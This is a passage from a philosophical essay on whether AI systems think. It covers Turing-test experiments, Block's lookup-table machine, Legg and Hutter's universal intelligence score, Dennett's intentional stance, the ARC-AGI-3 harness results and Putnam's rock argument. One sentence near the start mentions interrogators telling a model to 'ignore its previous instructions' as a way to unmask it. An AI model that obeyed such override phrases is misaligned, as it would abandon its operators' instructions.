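In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about the witness's day or personal details in 61 percent of conversations, and about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12 percent of conversations included the tests of knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. They took typing errors as a sign that the witness was human, and some interrogators said only that they could tell.

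The most successful interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for disrupting a language model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models handle these topics well because people have written so much about them.

In the Finnish games, judges who relied on style often chose wrongly. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness said, in colloquial Finnish with a missing comma, not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first as the human because of the missing comma and the colloquial forms, but it was the machine. Judges gave colloquial language as their reason 23 times,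 and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

So people who write correctly are most at risk of failing, like the person the Loebner judges took for a machine. Ignorance can help a person pass, since verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games tended to be accurate when the interrogator judged a witness human for not knowing something any AI would know. ELIZA won some of its games because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude.

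These cases also help explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, and that its best possible score is 50 percent. Jones and Bergen answer that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. Real people match the idea of a person to different degrees, and a machine may match it better than most people do. They conclude that the game tests humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

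Segersven and Henttonen go further and say the game tests whether a witness can pass as a member of a particular social world. They cite an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a language model had mastered the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On that account, a person who has never climbed would presumably fail too, and nobody would conclude that they cannot think.

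### Two ways to read a pass

Suppose a model keeps passing, even with sharper judges and longer conversations. The man's colleague could say that conversing in this way is what thinking is, so nobody needs to know anything more about the model to conclude that it thinks. Philosophers call this kind of view behaviourism. Or she could say that passing is a reason to believe the model thinks, though something she learns later might outweigh it. Philosophers call such evidence defeasible. A wet pavement is defeasible evidence of rain, because someone may have been watering the flowers.

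Turing gave an argument that fits the more cautious conclusion. He said that, strictly speaking, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Since nobody can do this, we adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. If a conversation is enough reason to assume that a stranger thinks, he saw no good reason not to assume the same of a machine that converses equally well.

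Chen, Belkin and colleagues also treat behaviour as evidence in the most prominent recent argument of this kind, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*. They say that AI already has human-level intelligence. They open with GPT-4.5's 73 percent but rely on much more evidence than that. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third. They argue that if we call individual people generally intelligent on such grounds, we should say the same of the models.

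In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the comment confuses performance on individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole. This is partly a complaint about the quality of the evidence, and testing on better tasks could address it. We also judge people's intelligence from what they do on particular occasions, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues need to say what other evidence they would accept.

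Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes and judging each by its output, as Chen and colleagues do. He says that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour, and people first formed the concept of intelligence from human beings. Engineers built the language model, however, and they know that it works by statistical prediction of tokens. He argues that this mechanism already explains the model's behaviour, so we have no need to add intelligence to the explanation. On his view, showing that a machine was intelligent would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

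He is right that the same behaviour can support different conclusions when the rival explanations differ. A tourist who says "good morning" in perfect Finnish may have learned only that phrase, so it is weak evidence that he speaks the language. Similarly, a model trained on billions of sentences by people who think might sound thoughtful for reasons that do not apply to a child.

But the requirement he ends with is too strict. The mechanisms of the brain presumably account for everything people do. If neuroscientists worked out those mechanisms, the requirement would imply that people were no longer intelligent, so it passes the human control only while we don't fully understand brains. An explanation by mechanism also doesn't have to exclude one by reasons, as in the case of the woman and her umbrella.

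Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, leaves open whether the models are really intelligent, though he thinks they may well not be. In his reading, Turing's game describes how we come to treat something as intelligent, and this matters more than what intelligence really is. He distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has an ordinary chat with the machine and cannot tell it from a person, or does not care to. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes the machine for the features that experts count as part of intelligence, and fails it if it lacks some of them. The same model can therefore pass with one judge and fail with the other. Since there is no single Turing test, Rapaport would prefer to ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges.

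He is surely right about how people behave. Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search has treated the machine much as they would treat a well-informed person, perhaps without noticing. But this will not settle the colleagues' argument, because the man already knows that people treat the model as a thinker and believes they are mistaken. Rapaport separates whether a model has passed from whether it passed in the right way, and the man doubts the latter.

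### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* contains the best-known argument that a machine could pass a conversation test without being intelligent. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation on any subject by looking up every reply. Philosophers often call it Blockhead.

Its programmers first set a time limit, say an hour. Because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people can type only so fast, the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. The programmers list them all. Most are gibberish on both sides. The programmers keep only those in which one party, whose part the machine will play, always responds sensibly. The other party, the interrogator, may type anything.

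The machine now needs only to search the list. Suppose the interrogator types "Do you like rain?" The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and sends the next line, perhaps "Only from indoors." The interrogator asks what is wrong with getting wet. The machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and sends the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up. The programmers have already anticipated whatever the interrogator types and stored a good reply.

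Block said that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence its conversation shows belongs to the programmers, who worked out each reply in advance.

One might object that programmers are responsible for everything any program does, so Block's argument would rule out all intelligent machines. Block replied that writing down an answer is different from giving a machine a general way to find answers. A programmer who provides a general method may have no idea what the machine will come up with, whereas somebody has already thought of everything Block's machine will say.

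Block directed the argument against an improved form of behaviourism. A single good conversation could be luck, so a careful behaviourist will say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. Block's machine has this capacity for an hour, and a longer conversation would only require a longer list. If the machine still does not think, then thinking cannot consist of good conversation, however long it lasts. Whether behaviour is intelligent must then depend on how the system produces it, a doctrine that Block called psychologism. He did not require a machine to work as people do, since there might be many ways of producing intelligent behaviour, but he ruled out searching the list.

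A determined behaviourist can answer that the machine does think, and that we feel otherwise only because we have never encountered one. I know of no test that would change this person's mind, but few people find the answer attractive.

### The size of the table

Nobody could build the machine, and it is easy to see why by counting in tokens. Suppose there are 50,000 different tokens and the table needs one reply for every possible input. For inputs of one token it needs 50,000 entries. For inputs of two tokens it needs 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion. Each further token multiplies the number by 50,000 again, so for inputs of 100 tokens the number of entries is

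50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 8 × 10^469,

or roughly 10^470. A hundred tokens come to about 75 English words, which an interrogator can easily type in five minutes. Shorter inputs hardly change the total, because all those of 99 tokens add only one part in 50,000. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. If each atom could hold one entry, the table would need about 10^390 universes.

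Most of these inputs are nonsense, but the table has to include them because some of Jones and Bergen's most successful interrogators typed nonsense on purpose. Even without them, if the interrogator had only ten reasonable choices for each token, there would be 10^100 inputs of 100 tokens, which is 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the Llama in the experiment, takes up about 140 gigabytes, or 1.4 × 10^11 bytes. That is enough space to store a 56-byte reply to every two-token input. There are 1.25 × 10^14 three-token inputs, about 900 for every byte, so a complete table for them would not fit. A model of this size that gives sensible replies to arbitrary paragraphs cannot be looking them up in a complete table.

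The same reasoning applies to people. If we assume a brain can store a million gigabytes, it has room for a complete table of three-token inputs but not of four-token inputs. So we have at least as much reason to believe that the man's colleague isn't a lookup table as we have to believe that she is honest.

### Do limits of size belong in the test?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to such numbers. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he argues that limits on resources belong in the criterion for thinking. Any finite stretch of behaviour, however clever, could in principle come from a big enough table. If we ignore size, then, no behaviour can distinguish a thinker from a table. If we do not ignore it, the two are easy to tell apart, because the table grows exponentially with the length of the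 conversation and a thinker does not. (He applies similar reasoning to the claim that a rock computes.)

Under the revised criterion, a system would count as thinking if it can converse sensibly on any subject and its storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A person meets the storage condition, and so does a language model. The model's adjustable numbers stay the same however long the input is, and the temporary memory it needs grows roughly in proportion to the input's length. Block's table converses well but is far too large, because its size grows by a factor of 50,000 with each word. ELIZA needs little storage but converses badly, and the rock does not converse at all.

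Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He said that his machine needs only to be logically possible, even if the laws of nature forbid it. The behaviourist claims that thinking is the capacity for sensible conversation. If that is true, anything with this capacity must think, in any possible universe. One imaginary counterexample is therefore enough to refute the claim, just as an imaginary married man with all the habits of a bachelor would refute the claim that a bachelor is anyone with those habits.

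I think both of them are right, because they answer different questions. Block refutes the view that thinking is just good conversation. But the colleagues want to know what to believe about an actual model, so they need to consider only explanations that might be true. A complete lookup table is impossible in a universe like ours, so its logical possibility doesn't make a long, varied conversation weaker evidence of thinking.

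A machine's size is only indirectly related to thinking, since being smaller doesn't make it more thoughtful. A system too small to store its answers must use patterns that many questions share. Adding 17 and 25 by carrying the one, for example, uses a method that works for any two numbers. A system with such methods may be doing some of what we call thinking when people do it, or it may be doing something much duller, as file-compression programs do. Aaronson's condition excludes the lookup table but doesn't establish what a compact system does instead.

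### When a model looks up only some of its answers

The calculation rules out a machine that retrieves every answer, but a language model might still have stored answers to common questions and have to work out the rest, well or badly. This possibility is much harder to dismiss, because 140 gigabytes is plenty of room for the capital of every country and thousands of ways to say that Monday was tiring.

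This bears directly on Jones and Bergen's results, because stored material would be most useful in small talk. Interrogators asked witnesses how their day was going, and the training text contains plenty of answers to that question. A model might win many such games by doing little more than recombining stored chat. It may have had to do more to stay consistent for fifteen minutes, but we can't tell from its win rate how much more.

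If the man says that a model which looks up some of its answers does not really think, his standard will also rule out the humans used as a control. Most adults remember that seven eights are fifty-six without working it out, and they say "fine, thanks" without consulting their feelings. A person who retrieves some answers can still think about others, and the same may be true of a model. The colleagues therefore need questions that a subject cannot answer from memory.

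Testers can guard against a lookup table by drawing questions at random from a very large set. There are about 4 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers. Llama 3.1 70B could store the products of only about one pair in 290 million, even if it used all its space for them and each took only one byte. So if a model of that size correctly multiplies ten randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, it has almost certainly calculated the answers. An adult with pencil and paper can also pass this test, but a rock cannot.

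The method also works for questions in words. The colleagues could write a question with five blanks, such as one about moving some animal out of some building with some tool, and fill each blank at random from a list of a thousand words. That makes 10^15 possible questions, about 7,000 for every byte in the model. They would still have to check that a sensible reply depends on the words in the blanks, because otherwise a subject could store one vague answer that suits every question. ELIZA worked rather like that. It had no table of conversations, and it could respond to new sentences by turning the user's words into a question.

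Even when the answer depends on the details, getting it right shows only that the subject worked something out. A calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers without having stored the products, but the man does not believe that it thinks.

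## Scores that can be computed for any system

A calculator is very good at arithmetic but can do nothing else, which is one reason people don't credit it with thinking. The man might be more impressed by a subject that did well at many tasks, provided nobody had picked the tasks to suit humans. Researchers have proposed several scores that measure this. The colleagues can compute them from a subject's inputs and outputs alone, so they can score either a rock or a person.

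### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put this into mathematics. An agent is anything that receives signals and sends signals back, and an environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game of chess or a series of coin tosses. On each turn the environment supplies an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent what its goal is. It has to learn that from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats. The agent's score is

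Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, represented by the rule that gives its next action for any history of signals. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit in that program.

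There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits what we have seen. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

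As a simple example of the sum, suppose there are only three environments, each lasting ten turns. On every turn, the subject either presses a button or waits. Waiting earns 0.1 per turn in the first environment, and pressing earns 0.1 per turn in the second. In the third, a light is on at random about half the time, and the subject earns 0.1 by pressing when it is on or waiting when it is off. Suppose also that the shortest programs for the three are 1, 2 and 3 bits long (real ones would be much longer), so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

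A rock never presses the button, so we can treat it as an agent that always waits. It earns 1 in the first environment, 0 in the second and 0.5 on average in the third. An adult has to learn the rules by trial and error, so suppose she earns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7.

Rock: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.5625

Adult: 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.7 = 0.6875

The adult scores higher than the rock, but the rock does surprisingly well, scoring higher than a subject that presses at random, which would score 0.4375. Legg and Hutter describe a more extreme case, a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that environments like this prevent any agent from scoring exactly 0. The rock therefore gets a positive score, and the colleagues would have to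 set a cut-off between the rock and the adult.

They also have to choose a reference machine, which is the more serious problem because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose both subjects behave exactly as before, but on a second machine the three programs are 1, 4 and 5 bits long, so the weights are 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32.

Rock: 1/2 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 + 1/32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.516

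Adult: 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/16 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.7 ≈ 0.472

Now the rock wins.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change like this. They found some reassurance in the fact that any universal machine can imitate another by running a translating program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. They expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter showed that on a badly chosen machine, any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow can get almost the highest score possible. Suppose the rule is to do nothing. An environment can be ordinary as long as the agent does nothing, but give no further reward once it does anything else. We can design a machine on which this environment has a very short program, and therefore nearly all the weight, so that doing nothing gets almost the highest score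 that any agent could. They also proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, scores almost 0 on some machines where other agents score almost 1.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine need only a short program to imitate some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

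The weights have drawn other criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below that level determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits can store about a dozen letters of text. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

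Nobody can calculate the full score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments. They were unsure how well a human would do, because much of the human brain specialises in what the senses deliver. They wondered whether some learning programs might outscore humans, so the positive control might fail.

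Legg and Hutter also say they do not care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent, which leaves them open to a version of Block's objection. If later rewards count for less and less, as in Leike and Hutter's version of the score, an agent can score very well by storing in a table what AIXI would do for a fixed number of opening turns.

The colleagues could fix a machine and a finite list of environments before they begin, which would give them a usable test with the same tasks for everyone. But the result would depend on the list they chose, and the mathematics was meant to make that choice unnecessary.

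### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging a system by how we can predict its behaviour, without using a list of tasks. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his account of two ways to predict what a thing will do. On the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to whatever it is made of. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. (Dennett also described a design stance, on which we expect a thing to do what its designer meant it to do.) In his view, something has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a comparison between the two stances, based on whether the intentional stance improves on the predictions physics gives us.

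A rock fails the test. We could say that a thrown rock wants to reach the ground, but then we would have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola. Newton's laws give us the parabola directly.

Dennett's example was a lectern. We could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. But we already knew that furniture stays where people put it, so we learn nothing new by attributing the belief and desire to it.

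A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" describes a mechanism, and "keep the room close to the setting" describes a goal. Both descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

For a person, the intentional stance easily gives the best predictions. If a man knows that his colleague wants to catch the nine o'clock train tomorrow morning and believes it leaves from platform four, he can predict where she will be to within a few metres, which he could not do by calculating the motion of her atoms.

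The language model passes too. Suppose somebody asks a model with web access to find the cheapest train that arrives before noon. We can predict that it will look up timetables and reject a cheaper train that arrives at one o'clock. Nobody could predict that by reading the model's billions of adjustable numbers. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot.

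This test therefore gives the right result for both controls and counts against the man's claim. He may reply that he never denied that talking this way is useful. People, including him, say that a chess program wants to protect its queen without supposing that it thinks.

He can also ask which beliefs and desires the model is supposed to have. In Jones and Bergen's games, we could predict GPT-4.5's replies by supposing that it was a shy young person who liked slang, or that it wanted to fool the interrogator. Both suppositions help, but they attribute very different minds to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and treats the stance as optional. It also doubts that anyone can tell agents from non-agents, even in principle, by checking whether their behaviour is the best for some task. *Formalising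 the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that we should still study thermostats using the intentional stance, even if sceptics are right that they lack something important.

### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues replace the judgement about which stance works better with a calculation. They compare two explanations of a subject's behaviour. It may be a device, which follows a rule about what to do in response to each input, or it may be an agent, which does whatever serves some goal. Before looking, they give each explanation a probability of one half. They then work out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each explanation. If D is its probability for a device and G its probability for an agent, Bayes' rule gives

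P(agent) = G / (D + G).

Their subject is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons, though it may make mistakes. In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The chance of exactly those moves was about 1.3 × 10^−8 for a device and 1.2 × 10^−5 for an agent, so the probability that it was an agent was

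1.2 × 10^−5 / (1.3 × 10^−8 + 1.2 × 10^−5) ≈ 0.999.

A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, as was one that turned whenever there was a wall ahead. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. When the triangle moved at random, neither the device explanation nor the agent explanation fit well, and the probability that it was an agent was 0.08.

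To try the method on a rock, we put it in this grid, add "stay" to the four possible moves, and observe that it stays put for ten turns. A device we know nothing about could have any habits. Averaged over all of them, the chance of staying ten times in a row is 1 in 1,001. For an agent that wanted a balloon, staying would be the wrong move every time. If each turn has just one right move, the chance that such an agent would stay ten times in a row is about 1 in 11.5 million, so the rock is almost certainly a device.

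But we left a goal off the list. Let the rock have a fifth possible goal, which is to stay where it is. An agent with that goal and an unknown tendency to make mistakes would stay ten times in a row with probability 1/11. Since this is one of five equally likely goals, G is now about 1/5 × 1/11 = 1/55, and

P(agent) = (1/55) / (1/1001 + 1/55) ≈ 0.95.

The rock scores as an agent, much as Dennett's lectern can be credited with a belief. We can correct this by adding a device that tends to stay put and giving it the same weight of one fifth. The probability then drops to about 0.49, which puts the rock on the borderline with the thermostat.

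Orseau and colleagues report a case in which their own list of possible explanations made as much difference. A triangle headed for one balloon, then changed direction and went for another. Describing the triangle as a device explained this overwhelmingly better than describing it as an agent if agents could have only one goal, but the agent description was better once agents could change goals. Allowing this seems reasonable, since people change their minds. Still, the result depended on which explanations the investigators considered, and they acknowledge that the probability is subjective.

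The main objection to Dennett is that a description's usefulness depends on who is using it, but whether my neighbour has beliefs does not seem to depend on anyone else. An engineer may find it easier to predict a thermostat from its wiring, while a child does better by supposing that it wants the room warm. A being that could track every atom would never need to attribute beliefs and desires to predict anything, but it would be strange if people lost their beliefs when it arrived.

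Dennett replied that this being could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered shares. But it would not see that he could have placed the same order with different movements, or by speaking, and that the market would have reacted in the same way. All these actions are ways of ordering the shares, whether or not anybody notices. Although we choose whether to take the intentional stance, whether it works depends on facts about the stockbroker.

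I find this convincing as a defence of the patterns. A person's behaviour contains so many of them that no sensible change to the list of devices would explain them away, and the same is probably true of a language model's. But the man can agree that the patterns are real and still ask what produces them. Block's machine would show them too, since its stored replies are those of somebody with sensible beliefs. Anyone who refuses to say that Block's machine thinks will also want to know about the inner process.

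### Learning an unfamiliar game

The computer scientist François Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a system may have acquired the skill through vast amounts of practice or stored the answers. In 2019 he proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which he called skill-acquisition efficiency. If one person reaches a given standard at chess in a month and another takes ten years, we would normally say that the first has more talent for it.

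Legg and Hutter deny that using fewer resources makes a subject more intelligent. They say a rat with human abilities would not be cleverer than a human merely because its brain was smaller. But their score is higher for agents that learn quickly from what they observe, and Chollet's latest test measures something close to this.

Chollet's first two tests used puzzles with coloured grids. The subject saw a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle was different, so memorising answers should not have helped. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that developers may nevertheless have trained models on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The puzzles number their colours this way, but the prompt did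 not include the numbering.

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only things like objects, shapes, simple physics and other creatures with their own aims. Most games take a person a few minutes. The 25 public games are for demonstration. Scoring uses 110 private games, which the designers deliberately made different from the public ones.

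A player's score depends on how many moves it needs to finish each level the first time it plays the game. If people need h moves and the player needs a, the player gets (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for using fewer moves than people. A player that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more because they are harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that this score would be the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

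A rock makes no moves, finishes no levels and scores 0, so this test avoids the problem of a rock earning rewards by waiting. Pressing keys at random scores only slightly higher. It occasionally wins a game's easy opening level, but the designers required that a million random steps should never win a later one.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that somebody solved each game. Ten members of the public tested each one, and it stayed in the collection if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored only 48 percent. On that estimate, the average adult would narrowly fail if the colleagues set the pass mark at 50 percent.

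### One network, two scores

When the test came out, the best language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results, along with scores for different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
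|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

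OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

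A better record of the game itself probably helped Astra, as well as retained reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little reasoning to retain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this run beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. It also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol was scored on the Standard harness.

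The Foundation originally had good reason to distrust special harnesses. In one experiment, a harness researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result was presumably the researchers' own. The Provider Adapter seems different, since ARC Prize describes it as a general way of managing memory. Nothing in that description supports the warning, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation.

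The two scores belong to two systems that share a network. If the man's claim is about what people use, the higher score is more relevant, because OpenAI says ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retain reasoning and condense long conversations. If he wants to compare models from different companies, the Standard harness is fairer, because it treats them all alike. He should say which of these he means before he sees the scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness.

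With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient and acknowledges that they did not. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had it. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with.

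The score also counts only the moves in the game, not what the network learned in training or what the tester learned in childhood. A sceptic could say that Astra had practised on so many similar problems that little was left to learn. The private games make this less likely, but cannot rule it out while the training data remain secret. If the man had predicted in March that no language model would learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, he would have to give up that prediction. He could still deny that learning such games requires thinking, but he would then have to say the same of the human testers or explain what they did differently.

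## Judging by inner process, and the rock that seems to compute

To explain what the human testers did differently from Astra, the man would have to describe how each arrived at a move. A teacher asks to see the working as well as the answer for a similar reason. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, distinguish competence, which shows in what a person succeeds in doing, from understanding, which concerns how her mind is organised. They suggest that we care about understanding because competence is hard to check directly. Passengers cannot watch a pilot land in every kind of weather, so they want to know that she understands flying. Philipp Koralus, whom they discuss, holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. Anyone who agrees with him needs only tests of behaviour. The man disagrees, so he needs a process criterion, a rule based on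 how a subject produces its answers.

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a mind carries out a computation, and that anything that goes through the same steps has a mind too, whatever it is made of. This is a form of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do in a system. By this test, a person would pass, a language model might, and a rock presumably would not. But the test requires an account of when a physical object goes through the steps of a computation. The mathematics of computing does not provide one because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, it deals with computation in the abstract. Philosophers call the relation between a computation and the object that carries it out implementation, and the rock passes on one simple account of that relation.

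### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam, who thought up the ant that traces Churchill, helped found functionalism and later turned against it. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A flashing lamp implements this machine if we let "on" stand for A and "off" for B.

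Suppose we watch a rock for seven minutes from noon. Putnam held that its complete physical state, down to the last atom, never repeats, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep disturbing it. Let s1 be the set of all states the rock is in during the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. We can then define state a as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and state b as being in s2, s4 or s6.

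| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock goes from a to b and back, as the automaton requires. For a different automaton, we would only have to group the seven stages differently, and for a longer run, we could divide the time into more stages. The method would work just as well for the automaton that a thinking brain implements, if there is one. If thinking consists in implementing the right automaton, the rock thinks, and the negative control has failed.

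In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. He says the wall is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle uses this to argue that nobody could discover that the brain is a computer. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone describes it that way, but he thinks an object computes only if somebody treats its states as symbols. He grants that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring causal relations among the states of the program. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain, because someone outside the system would still have to treat its states as symbols.

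Chalmers does not rely on the objection that a and b are only lists we drew up to suit ourselves, not proper states of the rock. Whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he knows of no objective way to tell a natural grouping of states from an unnatural one.

### What would have happened

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam looks only at what the rock did. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. A lamp still goes from on to off if somebody nudges it, but nothing about the rock ensures that its atoms would have ended up in one of the states on our list if a child had kicked it at 12:03. Putnam argued that physics determines the rock's next state. However, his argument includes everything that acts on the rock during the following minute, and Chalmers points out that Putnam may not use this information.

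An automaton may also have states that it never enters on a particular run. If we add two states, C and D, that lead only to each other, a machine that starts in A will never reach them. But an object that implements this machine would still have to go to D if it were in C. Putnam's lists contain nothing that corresponds to C or D, because he matched only one run of the machine, which computer scientists call a trace. A film of a chess game is also a trace. It shows every move the players made, but it cannot produce a reply to a move they did not make.

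Unfortunately, this requirement is easy to meet. Chalmers asks us to suppose that the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of states, perhaps by radioactive decay. A dial is any part that stays as it is set, such as a scratch that is either short or long. When the scratch is short, we count the odd stages of the clock as A and the even ones as B. When it is long, we count them as C and D. Then if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D, whether or not it was kicked. So a rock with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this sort.

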